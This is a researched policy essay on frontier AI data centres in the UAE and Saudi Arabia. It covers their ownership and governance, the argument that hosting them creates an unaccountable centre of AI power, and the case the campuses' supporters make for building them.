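# Frontier-Scale AI Compute in the UAE and Saudi Arabia and the Long-Run Balance of AI Power

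## The Gulf campuses and the states that host them

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are building AI data centres on a scale that few countries outside the United States have attempted. Companies backed by the two states provide the land and much of the money. American companies sell them the chips and will also run the computers in several of the projects. The largest plan, in Abu Dhabi, calls for 5 gigawatts of electrical power, more than many countries use.

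Both countries are hereditary monarchies, which is why the campuses have become a political issue as well as a commercial one. If advanced AI gives a large advantage to whoever can run a lot of it, it matters who controls the places where it runs. How much it matters depends on factors such as who owns a campus, whose workloads run there, and whether anyone in the host country could overrule the ruler.

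### Compute, and why it comes in megawatts

Compute is the processing capacity needed to make and use AI models. Nearly all of it is in data centres, on specialised chips that do a huge number of simple calculations at the same time. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading chips. They are called graphics processing units (GPUs) because Nvidia first made such chips for computer graphics.

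Developers use compute for training and inference. In training, they pass enormous amounts of text and other data through a model while software repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside it to improve its output. After training, these numbers, called the model weights, are for practical purposes the model, and they would fit on a few hard drives. Inference is running the finished model, whether to answer one question or to work for hours on a piece of software. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. A single answer takes very few, but a company with a billion users needs a great many, as would a government that wanted to run a hundred thousand AI agents at once.

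Anyone with a model's weights and enough chips can run it. The leading American developers therefore guard their weights closely. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

Builders measure the size of a data centre by its electrical power, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW). A gigawatt is a thousand megawatts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. They use power because chips go out of date within a few years and differ so much between generations that a count of them means little. The power supply lasts longer, and it limits how many chips of any kind a site can run. In October 2026, Humain, the Saudi state's AI company, equated 84 MW of new capacity with about 27,000 Nvidia chips, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). That is about 3 kilowatts per chip, which has to cover the servers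 and networking around it and presumably the cooling as well.

Humain's ratio would put more than 300,000 Nvidia chips in the first gigawatt at Abu Dhabi, but Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, an issue brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, expects around 100,000. Part of the gap may come from what people count as one chip, since Nvidia packages several processors together. To add up chips of different kinds, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, or multiples of the Nvidia H100, a widely used chip released in 2022.

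At full size, the planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

### The UAE-US AI Campus and Stargate UAE

In May 2025 President Donald Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, attended the unveiling of the UAE-US AI Campus, a group of data centres planned for 10 square miles of Abu Dhabi, with an announced capacity of 5 GW. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, is to build the campus and operate it with several American partners, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The two governments intend the compute for "US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are the handful of companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, that rent out computing at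 the largest scale. From Abu Dhabi they could offer fast service to the nearly half of the world's population that lives within 2,000 miles.

A week later, the partners announced the first large piece of the campus, a 1 GW cluster called Stargate UAE. According to *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (mohamedbinzayed.ae, 2025), on the UAE president's official website, G42 builds the cluster, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Oracle, an American cloud and database company, operate it. Nvidia supplies the chips, and Cisco supplies the networking and security equipment. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, is also a partner, with no stated role on the site. Khazna Data Centers, a G42 company, is developing the cluster with these partners, according to *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (Kamel, 2025).

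That article's title was at least premature. In September 2026 the first 200 MW was still "due to come online this year", according to a Reuters report published in The Straits Times as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Reuters' sources also expected the war with Iran to move the later phases to several sites around the country instead of one campus. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned.

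Stargate UAE's owner and its operators are different companies. An operator here means a company that runs a data centre's computers and decides whose work they do. Chavez found that G42 reportedly owns and pays for Stargate UAE and that its side looks after the physical facilities, while the American companies are to run the models and cloud services inside. As of October 2025, the partners had not published the details of how this would work from day to day.

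Some of the users will be Emirati. OpenAI promised in *Introducing Stargate UAE* to help the UAE use its tools in government, energy, healthcare and education, and to make ChatGPT available nationwide. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, spoke of connecting every Emirati government agency to the most advanced models. G42 also expects to run some chips itself. Chavez noted that a preliminary agreement between the two governments would reportedly let the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for systems that G42 operates.

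### Humain

In Saudi Arabia, nearly all AI work goes through one company, Humain. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund of about $900 billion, set up Humain in May 2025 to carry out its AI plans (Hancock, *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*, 2026). Sixteen months later, Humain's partners included Nvidia, Amazon Web Services (AWS), AMD, Qualcomm, Cisco, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, according to *From launch to IPO* (Arab News, 2026).

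In September 2026 Humain was aiming for 1.9 GW by 2030. By November it had raised that target to 3 GW, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026). The newer figure better reflects Humain's current plans, but it is still only a target. All the data centres in Saudi Arabia, regardless of owner, totalled 467 MW in the first quarter of 2026, by the official count that Hancock cites.

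The operator varies by project. Humain and AWS are jointly investing more than $5 billion in an "AI Zone", where AWS will run the cloud on its own servers. For its "AI factories", Humain buys Nvidia's chips itself, starting with 18,000 for a planned 500 MW cluster, and Chavez expects it to own and operate the whole installation. Saudi officials have described these chips as a sovereign asset for training national models that government, industry and universities would use. Although the press tends to report the AI factories and Stargate UAE together, they differ in that the Saudi state would not depend on an American company to operate the machines.

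Humain also wants foreign tenants. It and the Saudi developer DataVolt have begun work on the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus at Oxagon, the Neom development's industrial city on the Red Sea coast, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). In October 2026, the cloud company Nebius became the first customer for Humain's campus at Neom, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026). Humain added 84 MW to its Nvidia plans the same month, including 50 MW for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

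### Who decides in each state

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates: Abu Dhabi, Dubai, Sharjah, Ajman, Umm Al Quwain, Fujairah and Ras Al Khaimah (UAE Ministry of Justice, *United Arab Emirates Constitution*, Article 1). A hereditary ruler governs each. The seven rulers form the Federal Supreme Council, the highest authority in the state, and choose the president from among themselves for a five-year term. The president appoints the prime minister and the cabinet.

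The other emirates cannot outvote Abu Dhabi in the Council. Under Article 49, a decision on any substantive matter needs the votes of five of the seven rulers, including those of Abu Dhabi and Dubai, according to Julie M. Simmons's profile of the federation for the Forum of Federations. Abu Dhabi also holds most of the country's oil, and every president since the founding in 1971 has been Abu Dhabi's ruler.

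The UAE's nearest equivalent to a parliament is the Federal National Council, a largely advisory body of forty members. The emirates' rulers appoint half of the members, and citizens whom the rulers have put on a voter list elect the other half. The council debates federal bills and can propose changes, but the president and the Supreme Council can enact a bill over its objections.

The UAE's president faces one domestic institution with some formal power over him, since the other emirates' rulers could in theory decline to re-elect him. They have never done this to a sitting president. Dubai's formal veto belongs to another hereditary ruler and gives ordinary Emiratis no power over either man.

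Saudi Arabia's system of rule is simpler. King Fahd issued the Basic Law of Governance by royal order in 1992, and a later king can amend it the same way. Article 1 names the Quran and the traditions of the Prophet as the constitution, so the Basic Law does not formally have that status (Constitute, *Saudi Arabia 1992 (rev. 2005)*). Article 5 reserves the throne for the sons of the founding king and their descendants (*Saudi Arabia Constitution*). It also lets the king select and dismiss the crown prince by royal order. Under Article 6, citizens pledge allegiance to the king "in times of hardship and ease" (trans. in *Saudi constitution*).

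According to Saudipedia's *Basic Law of Governance in Saudi Arabia*, the Basic Law divides the state into judicial, executive and regulatory authorities and makes the king the final authority over all three. It also declares the judiciary subject only to Islamic law, which is in tension with the king's authority over it. But the king appoints judges and ends their service by royal order, so a Saudi court seems unlikely to stop him from doing what he wants with a data centre. He also appoints the members of the kingdom's Consultative Council. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who became prime minister in 2022, handles much of the daily business of government.

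Freedom House, an American organisation that grades countries on political rights and civil liberties, rates both the UAE and Saudi Arabia "Not Free", the lowest of the three classes in its yearly index, *Freedom in the World*.

Political scientists call a state an absolute monarchy when its hereditary ruler has a final say that no elected body or independent court can override. Saudi Arabia fits that description, and so does each emirate individually. Rulers still have to keep relatives, business families and foreign allies happy, which can restrain them considerably. But neither country has a domestic institution outside the ruling families that could remove a ruler, reverse a decision or force an explanation of one. Here, "unaccountable" refers to the lack of such an institution, not to how well anyone governs.

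### Where rule and ownership meet

Reuters says Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan controls G42. He is the UAE's national security adviser, the president's brother and Deputy Ruler of Abu Dhabi, and he chairs G42's board. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting* lists the other members, two of whom hold senior posts in the emirate. Khaldoon Al Mubarak runs Mubadala, a state investment fund that has also invested in G42, and Jassem Al Zaabi was chairman of Abu Dhabi's Department of Finance when Silver Lake, an American private equity firm, announced its own investment in the company.

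Americans also sit on G42's board. Brad Smith represents Microsoft, which bought a minority stake in G42 for $1.5 billion in 2024, and Egon Durban represents Silver Lake. Chavez nonetheless judges that the UAE effectively controls G42. G42 holds the majority of Khazna, with Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX as minority owners, according to Khazna Data Centers' *Khazna welcomes MGX and Silver Lake as strategic minority investors* (2025). Just two companies, G42 and Khazna, therefore link the national security adviser to the buildings of Stargate UAE.

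G42's ownership could change. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, chiefly to keep G42's access to American chips after about April 2027. They had not decided anything, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*, which relayed the report. A sale would give Americans control of the company, but the land, power supply and local police would remain Emirati.

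The overlap is, if anything, plainer at Humain, where Mohammed bin Salman chairs both the company and the PIF. On 1 November 2026, Arab News reported that Aramco, the national oil company, had completed its purchase of 49% of Humain, which left the PIF with 51%. Since the state also controls Aramco, the deal spread the cost of Humain without bringing in an independent owner. A stock market listing might eventually bring one in, and Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, has talked of listing in Riyadh and New York by 2029.

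In most countries that host large data centres, the government and the owner are separate, so a company can refuse an official who wants something from the machines and go to court. In Abu Dhabi and Riyadh, the official may also chair the company, and the courts answer to his family. Where an American company operates the chips, it is the only party on the site with both a reason and some means to refuse, but it depends on the same family for its electricity.

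None of this settles whether the campuses are dangerous. A ruler who owns a building full of someone else's computers might gain little more than rent, or something much closer to an arsenal. The danger depends on whether hosting compute on this scale creates a new centre of AI power under rulers whom nobody at home can check and, if it does, whether anything governments and companies agree now could still restrain those rulers once the campuses are running.

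## The argument that hosting creates an unaccountable centre of AI power

Most critics of the Gulf campuses make part of a longer argument and leave the rest implied. In its strongest form, the whole argument has five premises:

1. The UAE and Saudi Arabia will hold a meaningful share of the world's AI compute.
2. A government that has a data centre on its territory can eventually control it, whoever owns or operates the machines.
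3. Advanced AI turns compute into economic, military, intelligence and political power.
4. No institution in either country can remove the ruler, overrule him or make him explain himself.
5. The conditions that now restrict how the Gulf states use American chips will lapse, or a later American government will waive them, or the Gulf states will break them.

If all five are true, the campuses will create a new centre of AI power under rulers whom nobody in their own countries can check and no agreement signed today can restrain.

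The argument does not depend on either country's present ruler planning to misuse anything. A campus with its own power supply could easily outlast the ruler who approved it, and American presidents change more often. A critic can therefore think well of everyone who negotiated the chip exports and still accept the conclusion. The conditions would have to hold every year for decades, because a single failure would matter if AI were powerful enough at the time.

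### Which premises the conclusion needs

The conclusion requires premises 3 and 4. It needs premise 2 only where an American company runs the machines, and premise 5 only for the claim that no agreement signed today can restrain the rulers. Premise 1 is a matter of degree.

The argument depends most on premise 3. If AI turns out to be a useful but fairly ordinary technology, a campus provides rent and some jobs, and the other four premises could all be true without giving anyone much to fear. Premise 4 explains why critics would worry less about the same campus in Norway, but it adds nothing to the power a campus gives its host.

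For premise 1, whether a ruler needs a large share of the world's compute depends on what he wants to do with it. To influence American companies or other governments, he needs a share large enough that they would miss it. If he wants AI to run his own police, army and economy, he needs a large absolute amount, and it makes little difference how much more the Americans have.

"Control" in premise 2 could mean as little as a host government regulating a data centre like any other business. Transformer, a publication about AI and politics, reported in late 2024 that the country housing the compute gains influence over copyright, safety rules and who can use the chips. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, adds that a government can bargain more easily with a company that has already sunk capital into its territory.

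A host could also switch a site off, or hint that it might. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare this leverage with that of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, in energy markets. They think even a single-digit share of the world's compute would probably be enough to do real damage if the host could credibly take it offline. But a ruler who cuts the power loses the use of the AI too, so he can threaten American companies and their customers this way but gains nothing for his own army or police.

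To become a centre of AI power in the full sense, he would have to take over the machines and run them. That is harder, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues do not assume that hosting guarantees it. A host does not control the models in a foreign-run data centre just because the data centre is on its territory, and any version running locally falls behind without updates from the developer.

All this applies mainly to sites with American operators, like Stargate UAE. The Saudi state would not need to seize Humain's own AI factories, because it already controls them. American export conditions are the main limit on how the ruler can use the chips there, and the argument depends on premise 5.

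Premise 5 overlaps with premise 2, since a host that seizes a data centre also breaks its promises. Premise 5 adds less dramatic cases, in which the United States stops inspecting, lets the terms expire or trades them away. Without premise 5, the argument supports only the weaker conclusion that hosting creates a centre of AI power that the United States can restrain for as long as it wants to. Many critics would dislike that too, but it is much less alarming.

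The premises are also linked. The more power AI gives a state, the more a ruler stands to gain from taking over a site or breaking an agreement. But Washington would also have more reason to enforce the agreement, so it is not obvious which effect would be stronger.

### The critics of 2024 and 2025

Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, gave the bluntest version of this argument in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay on the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any mental work a person can. He published it in June 2024, almost a year before the Abu Dhabi campus was unveiled, and described the plans for huge Gulf clusters as rumours.

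Aschenbrenner expected companies to train and run AGI on the clusters they were then planning. He saw three risks in putting those clusters in a Middle Eastern dictatorship. Someone could steal the model weights, which is easier with physical access to the machines. The host could seize the data centres and build AGI itself once the race became tight. Even an unspoken threat of seizure would put the technology at a dictator's mercy. He compared having chip factories abroad to having uranium deposits abroad, and having data centres abroad to building and storing nuclear weapons there.

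The comparison helps his case less than he seems to have intended. The United States does keep nuclear weapons in allied countries, under American guard and with electronic locks, so a weapon's location doesn't determine who controls it. A stolen warhead would also stay useful for decades, while AI chips go out of date within a few years. His version also assumes that companies will train their leading models in the Gulf, which has so far lagged behind the United States. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was already running more than 200 MW in December 2025, about as much as the whole first phase in Abu Dhabi.

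*Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) made a more moderate case shortly before President Trump's visit to the region in May 2025. It argued that unlimited chip exports would leave the most important technology of the century "at the whims of autocratic regimes". Like Aschenbrenner, it drew a comparison with US dependence on Middle Eastern oil, which the country had spent half a century trying to escape and which had forced one president after another to humour the region's dictators. It also mentioned that Sheikh Tahnoun, the chairman of G42, is reportedly a "true believer" in the near-term possibility of AGI. If so, at least one of the people who would decide what happens to a campus already accepts premise 3.

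They objected to the amount of compute and who would control it more than to building in the Gulf at all. They would have let American companies build some data centres there with partners such as G42, but would have kept the companies' largest and most advanced operations out of the region. They would have limited Emirati firms to enough chips to train models a generation behind the best.

A week later, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy quantified this in *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good* (2025). They describe tens of thousands of chips over two or three years as a manageable risk. More than about 400,000 H100-equivalents over two years would put Saudi or Emirati companies on track to build data centres as large as the leading ones. More than a million by 2027, all for one company, could be enough to build the largest training cluster in the world.

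Under the reported agreement with the UAE, G42's share alone would cross the lower of those lines. G42 would receive a fifth of the 500,000 chips allowed each year, or 100,000. The article counts one of Nvidia's GB200 chips as about 2.5 H100s, so G42 would have 500,000 H100-equivalents after two years if exports ever reached the permitted maximum. The leading data centres have grown since 2025, so the same number of chips would now leave G42 further from the front than it would have then.

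Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy are less sure of premises 2 and 5. A state could pool several companies' chips to build one enormous model, but they think nationalising separate data centres and joining them up would be difficult, so they would prefer the chips to go to several companies rather than one. AI chips also need replacing after three to five years, so Washington could punish a breach by refusing to license the next batch, which they call its strongest tool for ensuring compliance.

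It works only if Washington is willing to use it, which Jordan Schneider of the newsletter ChinaTalk doubted. He commented on a critique of the Gulf deals by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, which ChinaTalk ran later in May 2025. Schneider was "generously" 15 per cent confident that the US government would solve the security problems and hold firm when industry and politicians pushed back. He asked what would happen when a king telephoned Trump because some official was trying to stop a shipment. In that scenario the conditions would fail because Washington did not enforce them, even if the Gulf states kept their promises.

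Schneider also came closest to stating the full conclusion, writing that the deals would leave the world with "three independent power-centers of AI hardware" when the United States could have had only China to deal with. If the United States insisted on selling to G42, he wanted American hyperscalers to at least hold the off-switch, roughly the equivalent of the lock on the warhead.

Mowshowitz was more worried about leverage. He argued that the host gains some even if every chip stays secure and under American control, because it can cut the electricity at any time. Defenders said the deals would tie the Gulf to American technology. Mowshowitz questioned which side would depend on the other, comparing the arrangement to a bank loan so large that a default becomes the bank's problem.

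He thought the deals could be justified if the United States really did decide what the compute was for, could rely on both states to stay friendly, and could not have got better terms. He also required that the deals be necessary, either because most of the chips would have gone unused without the Gulf, for lack of money or electricity, or because China had spare chips of its own to offer. He doubted that all these conditions were met.

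The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Mowshowitz quotes, asked who would have final control over the data centres, including the ability to shut them down. Cowen said that he did not know, but that as president he would probably do the deals anyway. The alternative he saw was that China might reach superintelligence first. So someone can take premise 2 seriously and still support the deals if the alternative looks worse.

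### Amodei's ranking

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, accepts much of the argument but ranks this danger well below the one from China.

His essay is about what he calls powerful AI, meaning models that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work by themselves for days or weeks. A developer could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Premise 3 is hard to deny for AI of this kind, since a government that controlled the data centre would control the geniuses. It is uncertain how soon, and how fully, real systems will fit the description.

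Amodei also argues that such AI would be especially dangerous in an autocrat's hands. Autocrats today need people to carry out their orders, and there are often limits to how inhumane those people will be. AI could remove those limits. He expects the main tools to be autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and strategic advice. Phillips-Robins and colleagues similarly note that economic growth requires skilled workers, who may demand political rights, and that an effective army can become a rival to the ruler. AI could make the ruler less dependent on those workers, and would make it cheaper to watch everyone else.

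This makes premise 4 more serious than it first appears. The rulers in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh face almost no formal checks on their power, but they still need soldiers, police and engineers who are willing to work. If AI replaced enough of them, it would weaken this informal check.

Amodei ranks four groups of actors by how much they worry him. The Chinese Communist Party comes first. Democracies that are competitive in AI come second, because AI tools need so few operators that a government could get around the safeguards against using such tools on its own people. Non-democratic countries with large data centres come third, and AI companies, including his own, come fourth. The passage on the third group does not name the UAE or Saudi Arabia, but it describes them well. It covers countries that have no leading AI developers and where companies from democracies often build data centres. Their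 governments, he writes, "could in principle expropriate the datacenters" and use the AI inside for their own ends.

He calls this a lesser risk than China for two reasons. Most of these countries are less repressive, and large data centres let a government run frontier models at scale but do not give it the ability to develop better ones, so a government that seized a site would have a model that fell further behind every month.

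The second reason is a good one when applied to other countries, because an army that relied on last year's model would be at a disadvantage against one with this year's. The reason is much weaker when applied to the ruler's own subjects. They would have no comparable AI, so an old model might be enough to repress them. Amodei himself writes that even if several powers held each other in balance, each could repress its own people, who would find it very hard to overthrow a government with powerful AI when they had none.

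Footnote 32 softens the passage further. Amodei writes that there are arguments for building large data centres in countries with varying forms of government, particularly if companies from democracies control them, since they could help democracies compete with China. He sees little risk in such sites unless they are very large, and on balance he advises caution about putting very large ones in countries where institutional safeguards and the rule of law are less well established. In the main text he proposes refusing to sell China chips, chip-making tools or data centres, but he makes no similar proposal for the Gulf. So his position is closer to a limit on size than to a ban. He doesn't say how large is too large, though a 5 GW campus would presumably count as very large.

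Elsewhere in the essay he raises a much stronger idea, though he does not quite adopt it. Perhaps the prospect of AI-enabled totalitarianism is so dark that people cannot accept autocracy as a form of government once powerful AI exists. He compares this to feudalism, which became unworkable with the industrial revolution. The parallel is odd, because he fears that AI would make autocracy work too well.

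The idea also implies that the location of data centres is secondary. An autocrat who rented compute in Texas would be nearly as unacceptable as one who had it at home, and neither a cap on chips nor an American operator would solve the problem.

Anthropic has Gulf investors, which is relevant to its chief executive's ranking of the Gulf below China. Four months before the essay, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) reported that the company had named Qatar's sovereign wealth fund as a "significant" investor in a $13 billion funding round. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reports that MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoun chairs, backed a $65 billion Anthropic round in 2026 and also owns stakes in OpenAI and xAI.

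Days after that report, Biddle (2026) accused Anthropic of a double standard in his Intercept article *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*. He wrote that the company warns that authoritarian governments must not lead in AI but seldom acknowledges in public that Abu Dhabi owns part of it. The investments give Amodei a commercial reason to be lenient towards the Gulf, but they don't make his argument wrong. Readers can judge for themselves whether a state without a leading AI developer is less dangerous than one with several.

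### Leaks to China and surveillance today

Along with this argument, critics often object that chips or models will leak from the Gulf to China and that both governments already use technology to spy on people. The hosting argument could hold even if neither claim were true.

Transformer described the main ways the technology could leak to China. Chinese agents could steal model weights more easily from a site abroad. A Gulf state could smuggle chips to China, rent Chinese customers time on them, or train models and send those. Much of the public argument in May 2025 was about these risks. David Sacks, who led the American negotiations as President Trump's AI adviser, said that diversion was easy to prevent because AI supercomputers are eight feet tall and weigh two tons, so an auditor could visit and count the server racks. Mowshowitz objected that someone could swap the chips inside for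 dummies, and that counting racks does nothing about remote access.

Even if Sacks was right and every rack stayed where it was for twenty years, the Gulf states would still have the racks. Success against leaks might even make the hosting problem larger. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy noted that G42 removed its Huawei equipment as part of its deal with Microsoft and sold its holdings in some Chinese firms. The more Washington trusts a Gulf company to keep chips away from China, the more chips it is likely to let that company have.

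The same article describes both governments as having sophisticated surveillance systems and a "disturbing habit of spying on U.S. citizens". Neither government needed a gigawatt campus for this. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy themselves estimate that tens of thousands of chips are enough for sophisticated intelligence analysis, and that controls at that level would be impractical because so many people can rent that many chips remotely. Blocking the campuses would therefore do little now to protect a dissident in Riyadh from surveillance.

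The hosting argument is about a later period and a much larger amount of AI. It would apply even to a ruler with a spotless record, because premise 4 is about what could stop him. A record of spying does make him more likely to use the machines for spying too, which is presumably why critics keep bringing it up.

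## The argument for building in the Gulf

Supporters of the campuses think mostly about the next few years, when nearly every country will buy AI from somebody, and they want the seller to be American. They care most about whose chips and software the Gulf uses. They are less concerned that its states are monarchies, since Washington has worked with them for decades, and they seldom discuss what a Gulf ruler might do with AI in twenty years.

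### What the American government wants

When President Trump toured the Gulf in May 2025, his officials talked mainly about technology. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that American companies would operate the data centres in the UAE and sell American-managed cloud services across the region. He described this as extending the American "tech stack" (the chips, cloud software and models that an AI customer needs). Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, wrote that the deals would help "lock in" that stack, The National's *Trump AI diplomacy* (2025) reported. A bank or ministry that builds its systems around Nvidia chips and American cloud services would presumably find it expensive to switch to a Chinese supplier later.

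David Sacks made the case most often. According to Economy Middle East, he said in Riyadh that the administration would scrap the Biden-era "diffusion rule", which would have limited chip exports to much of the world. He argued that every country would want to join the AI revolution and that the United States could bring the Gulf states onto its side by working with them. "If we reject them, we will drive them into China's arms," he wrote in a post quoted in DW's *Trump helps Gulf states become AI powers amid China fears* (2025). In July he pointed out that the United States already had hostile relations with Iran on one side of the Persian Gulf and asked, "Do we have to alienate everybody?" (The National, 2025).

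Sacks also wrote that the only question anyone needed to ask was whether China wished it had made these deals, and that of course it did (quoted in The Hill's *Trump walks ‘geopolitical tightrope’ in AI race*). He is probably right about China, but a bad deal could also pass this test. China would want the Gulf as a customer whether or not the Gulf later became dangerous, and it could envy the deals even if Washington had negotiated poor terms.

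In return, the Gulf states largely offered investment. Saudi Arabia promised to invest $600 billion in the United States, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025). The UAE promised $1.4 trillion over ten years. It also promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large as the ones it builds at home, according to Al Majalla's *The AI alliance rewriting Washington’s Gulf strategy*. If it keeps that promise, computing capacity in the United States will grow alongside its own, which would slow the growth of the Gulf's share of the world's compute.

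These are pledges, and the Emirati one works out at $140 billion a year, about a quarter of the UAE's current economic output. All six Gulf monarchies together sent $313 billion of capital abroad in 2024, according to *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*, a working paper for Rice University's Baker Institute (Alexander, 2026). The UAE alone would have to send nearly half that amount to a single country every year. It could raise part of the money by selling other assets, since the region's sovereign wealth funds hold more than $5 trillion, but the full investment is not yet certain.

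By 2026 officials had shifted their emphasis to defence. In July the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security made it much easier to ship advanced chips to the UAE. Its *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cited the country's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February. The department also mentioned decades of joint work against Iran and its proxies, and the UAE's place as the largest American trading partner in the Middle East, according to the Reuters story *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). But Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, found it unclear what the United States had got in return.

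The war gives supporters some of their best evidence, because the UAE suffered for siding with Washington. Iran fired thousands of drones and missiles at the country. Even so, the Emirati ambassador in Washington wrote in March that the $1.4 trillion plan would stay on track, according to *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'* (Combs, 2026). A state that wanted only chips might have distanced itself from the United States.

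Sacks drew a different lesson from the attacks, saying that month that he didn't think Iran would be bombing Emirati data centres if they were serving China. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the two data centres Iran hit in the UAE in March belonged to Amazon Web Services. The attacks show that Iran treats American-owned sites as American, but it would have had little way of knowing who rented time on G42's machines.

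### OpenAI's reasons

Stargate UAE was the first project in OpenAI for Countries, a programme for governments that want to build on what OpenAI (2025) called "democratic AI rails". The company initially planned ten such partnerships. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, hoped to bring as many countries as possible "onto the U.S. rails", according to Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025). This is essentially the government's argument about the tech stack. Fortune (2025) reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, adapted it for customers at a forum in Malaysia. "Infrastructure is destiny," he said, and he argued that the programme would help countries determine their own future in AI when most could not afford to create a competitor of their own.

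OpenAI wrote that the programme was rooted in democratic values. In Abu Dhabi, "democratic" can only describe where the technology comes from, since the government that will use it is not a democracy. OpenAI did not explain in its announcement how the government would take on those values by using the model.

The commercial reasons are easier to follow. The Stargate UAE agreement also included Emirati investment in OpenAI's American data centres. Alexander notes that by November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was speaking of $1.4 trillion in commitments to data centres. The Gulf's sovereign wealth funds are among the few investors that can help pay for commitments of that size. Their money probably mattered at least as much as the rails.

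### What the Gulf governments want

Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, is probably the most systematic defender of the campuses. In *AI, the Gulf, and the US*, Soliman (2026) describes AI as a hedge against the decline of oil. Oil still funds the Gulf states, but the income and influence it brings are starting to shrink, and their governments want to spend today's revenue on something that could replace it. They also want to produce AI themselves after decades of buying other people's technology.

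Alexander adds two reasons specific to these economies. They depend heavily on low-skilled foreign workers, and their governments want to rely on them less, so automation looks more like a clear gain there than in most countries. Data centres also give the Gulf a new use for its energy, since a state worried about future demand for its gas can burn it at home and sell the computing.

Both countries also want AI that works well in Arabic for schools, hospitals and government offices, but this is a smaller motive. Humain offers an Arabic model, ALLaM, and the UAE released Falcon Arabic in 2025. Both models came out before the first phase of Stargate UAE was ready, so the desire for Arabic AI can't explain plans for gigawatts of computing capacity.

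Exports come closer to explaining them. Soliman expects the Gulf to become a back end for AI across Asia and Africa, and the Saudi government hopes for the same. In November 2025 it signed an AI partnership with Washington meant to use the kingdom's land, energy and location to serve "local, regional and global demand" (Arab News, *Saudi Arabia and US sign 'Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership'*, 2025). How much of that demand will arrive is uncertain. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that distance hardly matters for most uses of AI today, though it may for robots or live translation. Many countries also require some data to stay within their borders, so a campus in Abu Dhabi can't handle that data.

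Soliman, a leading supporter of the campuses, writes that Gulf leaders see AI as a "force multiplier" for defence and intelligence as well as for finance and healthcare, and that they know offering partners both oil and compute would increase their leverage. He largely agrees with the critics that compute turns into power, but unlike them, he thinks the United States should want a share in that power.

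### What a faster start is worth

Almost everything so far is declared intention. The most careful estimates of the economics come from two of the critics, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy. For their June 2026 Carnegie paper, they and their colleague Teddy Tawil built a financial model of data centres and found that the UAE was the best of ten countries to put one in.

The model considers a hypothetical 100 MW data centre equipped with Nvidia's GB200 chips, which is large but no longer big enough to train a leading AI model. For each country, it estimates what the site would cost to build, equip, power and staff, how the government would tax it, and how soon it would open. It then estimates twelve years of income. It assumes that a chip rents for about $10 an hour at first and for less as newer ones appear, that chips are in use 70 per cent of the time, and that the owner replaces them every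 four years. At the end of the twelve years, the model adds a resale value of eight times the site's average yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. It discounts all the cash flows by about 6 per cent a year, after inflation.

The American version of the site is worth roughly $10 billion. Opening it a year late would cost about $550 million, or 5.5 per cent of its value. Most of this loss comes from discounting. At a rate of 6 per cent, delaying everything in a $10 billion project by a year reduces its value by about $570 million. According to the paper, a company racing its rivals to train better models might lose a good deal more, but that loss would be in addition to the $550 million.

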